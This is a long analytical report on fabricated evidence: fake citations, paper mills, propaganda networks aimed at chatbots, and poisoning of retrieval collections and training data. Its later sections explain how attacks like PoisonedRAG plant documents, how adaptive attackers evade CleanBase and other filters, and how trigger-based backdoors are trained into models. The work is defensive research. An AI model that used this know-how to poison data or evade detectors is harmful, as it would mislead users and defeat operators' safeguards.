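Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, explained how Topaz's reference audit worked. *The Lancet* published it in May 2026. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and the team worked in four steps:

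1. They kept every reference with a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed gives to each paper it lists. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.
2. Software retrieved the record for each number and compared it with the details in the reference.
3. Where the two didn't match, filters removed mistakes in text extraction, and a small language model removed references that had merely shortened a real title.
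4. Software searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If any of them listed the paper, the team counted the reference as an error. If none did, they counted it as a fabrication.

Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, when one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the precision, the share of flagged references that were actually fabricated, at 91%. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

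Only about one in 24,000 of the checked references was fabricated, yet most flags were right, because a real paper is rarely missing from four databases at once. If the 91% holds for all the flags, about 360 were wrong, which is a false positive rate of roughly one in 270,000.

The team didn't measure the audit's sensitivity, which may be low. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch one only if a person or software had attached a wrong number to the reference. The audit didn't check the other 28.5 million references.

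Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a different approach. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team had used. Some genuine references always fail to match, for instance because of a garbled title. The share that failed was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then it rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier rate as ordinary error and attribute only the excess to AI:

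invented references = N × (u − u₀),

where N is the number of references, u is the current unmatched share and u₀ is the share before language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until the end of the year.

In August 2025 the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references. The highest rate in the *Lancet* audit was 56.9 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.015% of references, so the two estimates differ almost twentyfold. The references that Topaz's team left out probably explain much of the gap. But the subtraction also assumes that nothing else has changed since 2022. If authors now cite more real work that the databases don't list, the method counts some of it as invented. It also can't show which unmatched references are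 fake, so an operator could use it to estimate how much of a collection is affected but not to clean it.

### Carelessness and planted evidence

A fake reference usually comes from an author who trusted a chatbot. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fake references, while 246 had three or more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in all four collections. Fake references were also more common in papers whose wording suggested AI use, in papers by small teams, and among authors with few earlier publications. We would expect these results if many people each accepted a few chatbot suggestions without checking them.

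Some cases look more organised. CIDRAP describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues considered this consistent with a paper mill, but Practical Neurology notes that their analysis could not determine the cause.

Someone who plants evidence has good reason to avoid fake references, because they attract suspicion and real ones look just as convincing. A fabricator can easily remove the fakes by looking up each reference, and can then cite real papers that don't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than fake references and harder to detect. An AI system should therefore distrust a sentence that relies on a fake reference, but treat the reference as only weak evidence that the whole document belongs to a campaign.

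Looking up references may also become less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues followed a set of preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent papers because real papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues' procedure accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented study can pass once enough authors have copied the reference.

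### Invented authors

Language models invent people as well as papers, and they tend to reuse the same names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) prompted roughly twenty models for fictional experts, using 30 different requests. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4, and Aris Thorne in 93% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's models tended to use Elara Voss, though less strongly.

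Some names also tend to appear together. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, 23% of the replies contained both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The names appeared in 60% and 30% of the replies, so 18% would contain both by chance. That excess is small, although Brzozowski and Chung describe such pairs as far more common than chance would produce. The excess is clearer for Claude Opus 4, at 20% compared with 10% expected by chance.

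Brzozowski and Chung then searched for such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a permanent identifier for it. A search for two nonexistent journals returned 1,655 suspicious records. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the server had registered 99% of them in March or April 2026. This gap alone is weak evidence, because honest authors sometimes upload old papers. But their uploads normally link to the publisher's version, and none of these records did.

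Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search hadn't used the name. This supports the idea that a language model supplied it. But those papers make up less than 5% of the records, so a search for the name alone would have missed nearly all the records. Because real people are also called Elena Vasquez, Brzozowski and Chung checked whether anyone of that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution. They acknowledge that some of their "ghosts" may still be real researchers.

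The signal is already fading. The name appeared in only 6% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the pair appeared in none. In *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), Brzozowski says that names may also become less useful for identifying a particular model as AI-generated text feeds back into training. A fabricator can easily remove the signal by choosing the names instead of leaving them to the model. The registration date is harder to fake because the server sets it. An adversary without access to the server can get a record dated 2022 only by registering it in 2022. Cryptographically signed provenance builds on the same idea.

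### The Pharmakon network

In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised their work. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. The paper's corresponding author had used two almost identical Hotmail addresses, and its funder, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, was missing from a registry of research organisations. Neither detail proves fraud, since a small funder may be unregistered. But a search for the funder's name led to 120 papers and book chapters with 312 authors in 40 countries. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the network was a fabricated research group.

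The papers had many of the usual signs of quality. They had appeared in 56 journals, from publishers including Elsevier and Springer Nature, and had a median of 41 citations. One graduate student was an author on all the papers and had 343 verified peer reviews, which an automated check might have counted as experience. About 78% of the listed organisations were real universities, research institutes or companies, but the rest included hotels and private addresses. By late 2025, publishers had retracted only three of the papers.

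Publication histories were not much help either. About 220 of the 312 authors (71%) had published between 2015 and 2018, before the network became active. Another 24 published only while it was active, which is more suspicious, but a student who leaves research after one project would have the same record.

McIntosh and colleagues point out that some of the authors might not have known that their names were on a paper. They excluded two papers, with 63 and 161 authors, from the main analysis because it seemed unlikely that everyone on them had taken part in misconduct. The original study reports that 30 of the authors had worked on grants worth roughly $117 million in total during their careers. There is no evidence that the network earned them that money, but *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) puts the proceeds of the fraud at over $117 million.

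### Editors and shared images

Some journals name the editor who accepted each paper, so investigators can look for editors who accepted unusually many bad papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, did this for 276,956 articles in *PLOS ONE*, which had retracted 702 of them. For each of 18,329 editors, they calculated the probability of getting at least the observed number of retractions by chance, given each year's retraction rate.

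For example, if 0.25% of articles are retracted on average, an editor who accepts 100 articles has about a 0.2% chance of three or more retractions. But if all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 articles, nearly 40 would reach three by chance. Richardson and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of editors, so that only about 5% of flags should be false.

They ran similar tests for papers with critical comments on PubPeer, and for authors whose papers went unusually often to flagged editors. Together the tests identified 45 editors, who had handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. This concentration is partly a result of the method, because the tests select people with many retractions. Better evidence of collusion is that 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and that one group sent most of their own submissions to one another.

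An AI system that rejected everything these editors had accepted would still lose a lot of material. The figures imply that the journal has retracted about 6% of those articles, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The true share of bad papers is probably higher, since journals miss many, but nobody knows by how much.

Duplicated images can also link papers. Papers about different experiments shouldn't contain the same picture, so Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports to connect papers that did. They found a network of 2,213 papers in 20 separate groups, the largest with 622. The groups contained clusters of papers that had mostly appeared at around the same time and with the same publishers, as expected if mills place papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213. One known fake can therefore lead investigators to hundreds of suspicious papers, though a mill could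 avoid these links by making new images for each paper.

Lists of bad journals go out of date because the businesses that sell publication in them can switch to other journals. Richardson and colleagues followed the website of a business that guaranteed publication in certain journals. After Scopus, a major index, dropped a group of these journals, the business replaced them with others. Methods like these also depend on earlier detection, because they start from papers that somebody has already retracted or criticised.

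### The Pravda network

Propaganda on the web is a real case for testing whether such methods transfer. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described at least 193 connected pro-Russian sites, now usually known as the Pravda network. The sites had no original articles. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, they republished Russian news agencies, officials and pro-Russian public figures, and a web company in Crimea played a central role in running them. EDMO, a European organisation that studies disinformation, adds that the sites had similar names and that the versions in five languages shared an IP address in Russia. Investigators could make these connections without deciding whether any article was true. Because the sites republished text, an operator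 could also look for them by searching for near-identical documents.

The sites publish far more than their readership justifies. PULSE-Z reports that they published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, and The Decoder notes that one of them had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Researchers therefore suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems, a tactic they call *LLM grooming*.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It asked about each story in three ways, which produced 450 responses. InfoRadar (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of responses, rebutted it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%.

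In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised this test because NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions and, they said, had counted some answers that identified a story as disinformation. They repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one cast doubt on the claim or rejected it.

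Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to *data voids*, topics with few reliable sources, rather than to grooming. They reason that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of questions. But publishing large numbers of articles should affect answers first on topics with the fewest competing sources, so their results also fit grooming that succeeds only in data voids. Their study was small, and its questions were all in English.

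Later research supports the view that data voids matter, but it doesn't rule out deliberate exploitation. The Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. GDI deliberately chose topics on which chatbots were vulnerable, so this result doesn't contradict the 5% figure.

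In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Because the share didn't rise before the election, the team attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. However, an assistant can cite a source without endorsing it, and the sources counted weren't limited to the Pravda network.

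GDI suggests that AI companies maintain a list of sites to exclude. Once investigators have established that hundreds of sites are under common control, the list could remove them together, even if each article looks like ordinary news. No published test seems to have measured how many false answers this would prevent or how many useful sources it would remove. A shared server, design or set of articles would not justify exclusion by itself, because small independent sites often share a server to save money, and local newspapers with one owner may share a design and many articles.

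Links from respected sites are a poor substitute for ownership records. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* shows that Wikipedia pages and user-written notes on X cite the network, so a ranking system that rewards links from trusted sites could favour it. False claims can also appear on sites with no obvious connection to a known network. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 chatbot answers about claims from another Russian propaganda group. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and Demos warned about false material on sites that look credible.

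### The cost of a false history

Dominy compares tracing references, authors and networks of sites to authenticating a painting, where the picture is easier to forge than the records of its past owners. The comparison holds for some connections, but others are very easy to fake.

| Connection | What forging it requires | Genuine sources that may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| References that exist | A database search | Authors who cite local reports or unlisted journals |
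| Authors with earlier papers | Recruiting or paying established researchers | Students and independent researchers |
| An old registration date | Waiting, often for years | Anyone writing about something new |
| Citations from other papers | More papers or cooperative authors | Recent papers and work on obscure topics |
| Separate owners and servers | Extra accounts and hosting fees | Small sites that share a host |

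A large company facing regulation could easily afford five papers at paper mill prices, which would cost between $5,000 and $125,000 in total. It could also recruit respected academics to sign ghostwritten papers. Because these academics have genuine publication histories, the tests in this section would probably find nothing wrong with the papers unless someone discovered the company's role.

Time and the risk of exposure are more serious obstacles. An adversary who needs to influence an answer next month can't create a ten-year record by then. Building one also requires more papers and more people, any of whom may make a mistake or talk. If the papers cite one another or share a funder, one discovery can expose them all, as it did with Pharmakon. Keeping them separate reduces that risk, but then each paper needs its own authors and reputation.

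Strict rules would also harm genuine newcomers. A rule that flagged anyone who hadn't published before 2019 would have caught about 29% of the Pharmakon authors. If one genuine author in ten were also new, and one author in a hundred belonged to such a network, only about 3% of the flagged authors would belong to one. Requiring a verified identity could flag even more genuine authors, because Richardson and colleagues couldn't obtain ORCID identifiers, which distinguish researchers with similar names, for 91.2% of *PLOS ONE* authors. A verified email address doesn't guarantee honesty either. Brzozowski and Chung describe a ResearchGate profile with a verified university address and 35 uncited papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, some with co-authors whose names language models tend to produce.

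An AI system could use connections more safely by counting linked documents as one source instead of deleting them. If five retrieved articles come from sites with the same owner, together they are little more evidence than a single article. A mistake would do less harm, because the system could still use an honest newcomer's work. In a data void, however, those five articles may be all the system retrieves, and it would have to tell the user that its answer rests on one source of unknown reliability.

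## Finding clusters of planted documents in a retrieval collection

Fraud investigators often find fabricated work because items that should be independent are too alike. Carlisle recognised altered copies of the same patients' data in three trials, and paper mills reuse stock sentences. An adversary who plants documents in a retrieval collection usually plants several for each target question, so that they fill most of the places in the prompt. These documents tend to resemble one another too, because they all have to match the same question and support the same answer. An operator can look for this resemblance without knowing which questions the adversary chose.

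### How CleanBase works

Jin and colleagues built their detector, CleanBase, on this idea. It compares documents by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for them. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The operator runs CleanBase on the whole collection before the AI system uses it:

1. Convert every document into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which need not be the retriever's.
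2. Link each document to the ten documents most similar to it.
3. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities.
4. Keep only the links with a similarity above μ + zσ, where z is normally 2.5.
5. Flag every document in a *clique*, a group of three or more documents that all have links to one another.

Suppose the links have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06, which makes the threshold 0.85. CleanBase would flag three documents with pairwise similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. If the last figure were 0.80, it would flag none of them unless they belonged to another clique. Removing the weak links is essential because a document's nearest neighbours are often neighbours of one another. Without step 4, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of genuine documents.

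Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on both error rates. The bound on false positives depends mainly on p, the probability that two documents not planted for the same question exceed the threshold. It rises with p, the size of the collection and the number of planted documents. The bound on misses depends on s, the probability that two documents planted for the same question exceed the threshold. A clique of three needs three links, so CleanBase should catch at least about s³ of the planted documents if other documents don't displace them from one another's ten nearest neighbours. If s is 0.9, it should miss at most about 27%.

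The bound on false positives has little practical use. If p is 0.01 and the adversary has planted 500 documents, the bound is far above 100%. To get a bound of about 1% in a collection of 2.68 million documents, p would have to be around one in a million. The proof also assumes that similarities are independent, but two documents that both closely resemble a third will probably resemble each other. Cliques of genuine documents are therefore likely to be more common than the formula predicts.

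### Measured error rates

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against nine attacks on six collections, ranging in size from 5,183 scientific documents to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. Five of the attacks plant explicit commands to the model, and the other four are designed for RAG. Two of those four are versions of PoisonedRAG, in which each document combines text that gets it retrieved with a passage supporting the wrong answer. The black-box version uses the target question as the retrieval text, while the white-box version optimises that text using the retriever's embedding model. GASLITEing optimises passages to rank high for the target questions, and Phantom's passages are retrieved when a question contains a trigger.

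The table compares CleanBase with two detectors that examine each document separately, PromptGuard and DataSentinel. The figures are averages over the six collections.

| | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine documents wrongly flagged | 1.6–1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
| Missed: five attacks with commands | 0–2.0% | 0–0.1% | 19.0–69.8% |
| Missed: PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
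| Missed: PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| Missed: GASLITEing | 0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Missed: Phantom | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |

PoisonedRAG is the closest of these attacks to manufactured evidence because its passages can mislead a model without containing a command. DataSentinel missed nearly all of these passages. PromptGuard caught more, but it also flagged over a quarter of the genuine documents. Comparing documents with one another clearly worked better than either detector.

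CleanBase's results varied widely between collections. It missed only 4.4% of the white-box PoisonedRAG documents in SciFact, a scientific collection, but 72.6% in Natural Questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages. Deleting the flagged documents reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG attacks from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA, another Wikipedia collection. On Natural Questions, the success rate of white-box attacks fell only from 91% to 73%.

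HotpotQA also had the highest false positive rate, 4.0%, or about 209,000 of its 5.2 million genuine documents. If the adversary had planted 500 documents there, only about one in 420 flagged documents would be planted.

### The genuine documents it flags

CleanBase flags a genuine document if at least two others in the collection closely resemble it, as encyclopedia articles on successive seasons of the same football club might.

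Jin and colleagues tested whether other documents make up for such losses. They sampled wrongly flagged documents, had a language model write a question from each, and measured how closely the RAG system's answers resembled reference answers. The average score fell only from 83.4% to 82.8% after CleanBase cleaned the collections.

This test probably understates the harm. The sample pooled false flags from CleanBase, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, and PromptGuard had produced far more than the others. The retriever found the source document for 93.8% of the questions before cleaning and 85.0% afterwards. CleanBase had therefore removed the source for only about 9% of the questions, and averaging over all the questions would hide most of the damage to that 9%.

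The argument from redundancy also has a weakness, because CleanBase deletes every member of a clique and so may delete a document together with the ones that repeat it. Keeping one document from each clique would preserve more information, but it would also leave one document from each planted clique in the collection.

### Clustering after retrieval

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, look for clusters only among the documents that the retriever has fetched. Their system fetches ten documents instead of five, removes near-identical copies and sorts the rest into clusters. It then scores each cluster of three or more documents by

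suspicion = r × log(n + 1) / d,

where r is the similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, n is the number of documents in it, and d is their average distance from its centre. The system deletes the cluster with the highest score. A group of documents is therefore most suspicious if it is relevant, large and closely matched, which could also describe a set of good sources.

In 862 of 900 cases, all the planted documents fell into a single cluster. With a Llama 2 model, the attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 77–87% to 2–8%, depending on the collection.

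Jiao and colleagues also tested the system without an attack. With ordinary documents, it removed 11.4% of the genuine documents and answered 90% of questions correctly. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages didn't reduce accuracy, but when they added paraphrases, the system removed 35.6% of the genuine documents and accuracy fell to 72%.

Even with ordinary documents, the clustering step deleted an average of 0.8 genuine documents per question. If an adversary targeted one question in a thousand with five documents, fewer than 1% of the documents this step deleted would be planted.

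### Fewer or less similar documents

An adversary who knows about CleanBase can plant documents that are less alike. Jin and colleagues tested this with adapted versions of PoisonedRAG. In the black-box test, the adversary knew the method but not its settings, and used a language model to reword the documents. In the white-box test, the adversary knew everything, including the detector's embedding model, and optimised the documents to differ from one another while still matching the question.

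| | Original attack success, no defence | Adapted attack success, no defence | Adapted attack success, CleanBase | Adapted documents missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-box, average | 52.7% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| White-box, average | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |
| Black-box, HotpotQA | 93% | 94% | 23% | 10.0% |
| White-box, Natural Questions | 90% | 60% | 57% | 100% |

The white-box adversary escaped detection almost completely, but lost about a quarter of the original attack's success. Rewording the documents reduced the attack's success less, and on HotpotQA with no defence it didn't reduce it at all. However, CleanBase caught most of the reworded documents.

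An operator could keep the embedding model secret to make the white-box attack harder, but CleanBase misses many more planted documents with some models than with others. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the original black-box documents with its standard model, 41.6% with a related model and 92.6% with a third.

GuardRAG did better against an adversary who knew how it worked. It removed 72% of the planted documents and reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 23%. But this adversary only chose the best five of 15 candidate documents, which is probably a weaker attack than optimising the documents' text.

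Attackers can also evade CleanBase by planting fewer documents. Two documents can't form a clique of three, so CleanBase can't detect them unless they resemble a third. But planting fewer documents can also weaken the attack. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, reducing the number from five to two lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%.

Estimates of how often a single planted document succeeds differ greatly. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) put one PoisonedRAG document among ten, and it succeeded in about 5% to 30% of trials. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite success rates of 86% to 98% for another attack, CorruptRAG, which used one document per question. If CorruptRAG's rates hold in real systems, an adversary would lose very little by avoiding a cluster.

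### A filter that relied on one cue

Mohanty and colleagues' work is also a warning about detectors that look excellent before anyone tries to evade them. They combined a screen that scores each document, a ranking of the remaining documents by trust, and a vote by three language models. This combined defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

Nearly all of that protection came from checking whether a document begins with the exact target question, as black-box PoisonedRAG documents do. The screen adds 0.5 to a document's score for this and blocks any document that scores at least 0.5. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the question and gave the documents ordinary titles, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31. All 500 passed the screen, as did the adapted documents in two other collections.

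The attack then succeeded in 62% of trials with the defences and 56% without them. Adapting the documents lowered the attack's undefended success rate from 79% to 56%, but on HotpotQA it lowered the rate only from 89% to 86%, and the defences again provided no real protection.

The trust ranking favours documents that share many words with the others retrieved, which is the opposite of CleanBase's assumption. Planted documents scored higher than genuine ones on this measure once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. In MS MARCO, genuine passages shared slightly more words with one another than planted ones did, probably because web pages contain a lot of standard wording. The ranking failed to protect the system even though Mohanty and colleagues had labelled the planted documents as untrusted,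 which a real operator could rarely do.

Having the three models vote didn't help either, because they all read the same documents. When all five documents were planted, the models agreed almost perfectly and the attack success rate was 99%.

Similarity can therefore count for or against a group of documents, depending on whether their authors worked independently, which similarity alone can't show.

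### Looking at the model's attention

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, look for signs of poisoning inside the language model. As the model writes each token of an answer, it assigns *attention weights* to earlier tokens, which determine how much it draws on each of them. The team's detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that the answer gives to each retrieved document and divides it by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

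H = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ.

Entropy is highest when attention is evenly spread. If five documents receive equal shares, it is 1.61. If two of them receive 40% each and the other three divide the rest equally, it falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower when the retrieved set contained planted documents. D-SCAN uses a linear classifier to combine entropy with other measures of attention.

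In the tests, two of the five retrieved documents were PoisonedRAG documents. With ten sampled answers per question, D-SCAN's AUROC was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 on three sets of questions that require information from several documents. With one answer, which is more realistic for a live system, it was 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer.

Half of the test cases contained planted documents, a far higher share than most systems would encounter, and no adversary tried to evade the detector. The simpler method of asking a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to detect the poisoning came fairly close to the detector's performance, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85.

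Choudhary and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade a similar defence. Their filter repeatedly removes the document that receives the most attention, until attention is spread evenly enough across the remaining documents or the filter reaches its removal limit. The attacker, who had full access to the model and the genuine documents, optimised the planted text to change the model's answer without drawing unusual attention. The attack succeeded in up to 35% of trials, but preparing it took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question.

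Choudhary and colleagues argue that the trade-off between stealth and attack success is fundamental. If a few planted documents override a larger number of genuine ones, they must influence the answer unusually strongly, which leaves a trace. They acknowledge that finding this trace might take too much computing to be practical.

The argument assumes that planted documents are a minority and that the genuine ones agree on the answer. On a disputed question, genuine documents disagree, so planted ones may not need unusual influence. If the retriever fetches four genuine studies that find harm, four genuine studies that find none, and two planted studies that also find none, the planted studies could tip the answer towards no harm while receiving no more attention than the others. The filter may also remove good evidence, because a model's attention will also concentrate on a genuine document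 if it is the only one that answers the question.

### Short factual questions and disputed evidence

Most questions in these benchmarks have short answers that could be found in an encyclopedia. One asks for the area of a basketball court, and the adversary wants the system to answer 5,000 square feet instead of 4,700. Another asks for the capital of the Habsburg empire, and the planted answer is Paris instead of Vienna. There is little else to say in a document written to support such an answer, so the planted documents are likely to resemble one another.

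Fabricated studies of whether a pesticide causes cancer could vary much more. They could describe different countries, methods and groups of people, and report different effect sizes, while all supporting the same conclusion. This would make them harder to detect by similarity, and might make them more persuasive because they would look independent. The trade-off between stealth and success could then be much weaker than in the benchmarks, or disappear.

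The benchmarks count an attack as successful if the system gives a particular wrong answer, but a company defending its product may only need the system to call the evidence mixed. Among Jin and colleagues' collections, ArguAna is the closest to a disputed subject because it contains arguments. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded there in only 10% to 14% of trials, even though planted documents made up about 80% of the documents retrieved. This attack may be badly suited to arguments, so its low success rate is weak evidence about how a campaign designed for them would perform.

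Genuine research often forms clusters too, because trials of one drug describe similar patients and procedures in standard phrases, and reviews summarise the same trials. CleanBase uses one similarity threshold for an entire collection, so it could flag much of the literature on a heavily studied drug. Its false positive rate on SciFact was at most 1.0%, but that collection of 5,183 documents probably contains few studies of any one question. GuardRAG's test with paraphrased passages better resembles a repetitive literature, and in that test the system deleted more than a third of the genuine documents.

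Similarity also can't show which document in a cluster is false. Mohanty and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one number in a document left its cosine similarity to the original above 0.999. A study that found a large effect could therefore be in the same clique as one that found none, and CleanBase would delete both.

There seems to be no published test of these methods on a pool of fabricated studies about a disputed question. The methods are probably better suited to detecting low-effort campaigns in which many pages repeat one claim in similar words. Even then, the system should count each cluster as one source, as it would a group of linked websites. This would undervalue genuine replications, which resemble one another because they repeat the same study.

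## Screening training data

Training data is harder to screen than a retrieval collection. It runs to trillions of words, developers don't know in advance which questions an adversary has targeted, and a trained model retains what it learned from a document even after the document has disappeared. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of threats to health systems, describes screening by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive. At one minute per document, one person would need more than 2,000 working years to read the roughly 260 million documents used to train the largest model in the 250-document experiments.

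### Medical falsehoods in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training set that includes medical papers from PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. They replaced a small part of the ordinary text with false articles and trained language models on the result. Clinical reviewers judged passages from the models for harm, without knowing which model had produced them.

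Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more likely to spread medical errors. In that test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The rise is small, but the training data, The Pile, presumably also contains much accurate text about vaccines.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, probably because these benchmarks cover many subjects and the poisoning affected only a few. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about vaccines, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, while chance alone typically moves a score of 70% by about 1.4 points.

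*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) also found that false facts can leave general performance intact. The researchers further trained models on mixtures of true and false versions of the same facts. When at least half of the versions were false, more than 55% of answers switched from true to false. An adversary could hardly supply half of the text about a well-known fact, but might be able to for an obscure subject.

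### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is often cited as evidence that poisoning is easy. The team trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

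These documents contained no false evidence, and the trigger appeared nowhere else in the training text, so there were no genuine documents to offset them. The figure of 250 is therefore a better guide to invented subjects, such as bixonimania, than to vaccines, which are covered by a lot of genuine training text.

Gibberish should also be much easier to detect than a false study, because any measure of how predictable the words are will flag it. Graf and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested the effect of having a language model rewrite the training text. Rewriting removed the signal from attacks that used unnatural text, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

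If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, adding clean text won't dilute it, and a screen has to catch nearly all of the attack's documents. If the screen has sensitivity S, an adversary who needs n documents to get through must supply n / (1 − S). For 250 documents and a sensitivity of 90%, that is 2,500. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempted comments reach a training set. At that rate, the adversary would have to attempt comments on about 1.9 million web pages instead of 190,000. Even an imperfect screen could therefore make an attack harder, provided that the adversary can't easily adapt to it.

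When a developer tests the model also matters. The 250-document study did not check whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted triggers for AI agents in a 4-billion-parameter model, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Straight after pretraining, the attack succeeded on 0.2% of tasks, even with 32 attempts at each. After fine-tuning on examples, it succeeded on 22.5%. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a clean result at one stage doesn't guarantee one at the next.

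### False claims without a trigger

Two studies from 2026 planted claims instead of triggers. Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies included a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the same as in the vaccine test. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the adversary's company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training brought out the attack on agents, but in this experiment instruction tuning reduced the difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

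Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked whether poisoned training data can still affect a model that answers a question correctly. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on true ones. Each model then answered yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed program used only those answers to pick the country's capital from eight cities.

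With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but in the game the program chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching models. With fewer false statements, some models showed the opposite mismatch, which is more worrying for anyone checking a model. They still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led the program to the false one more often.

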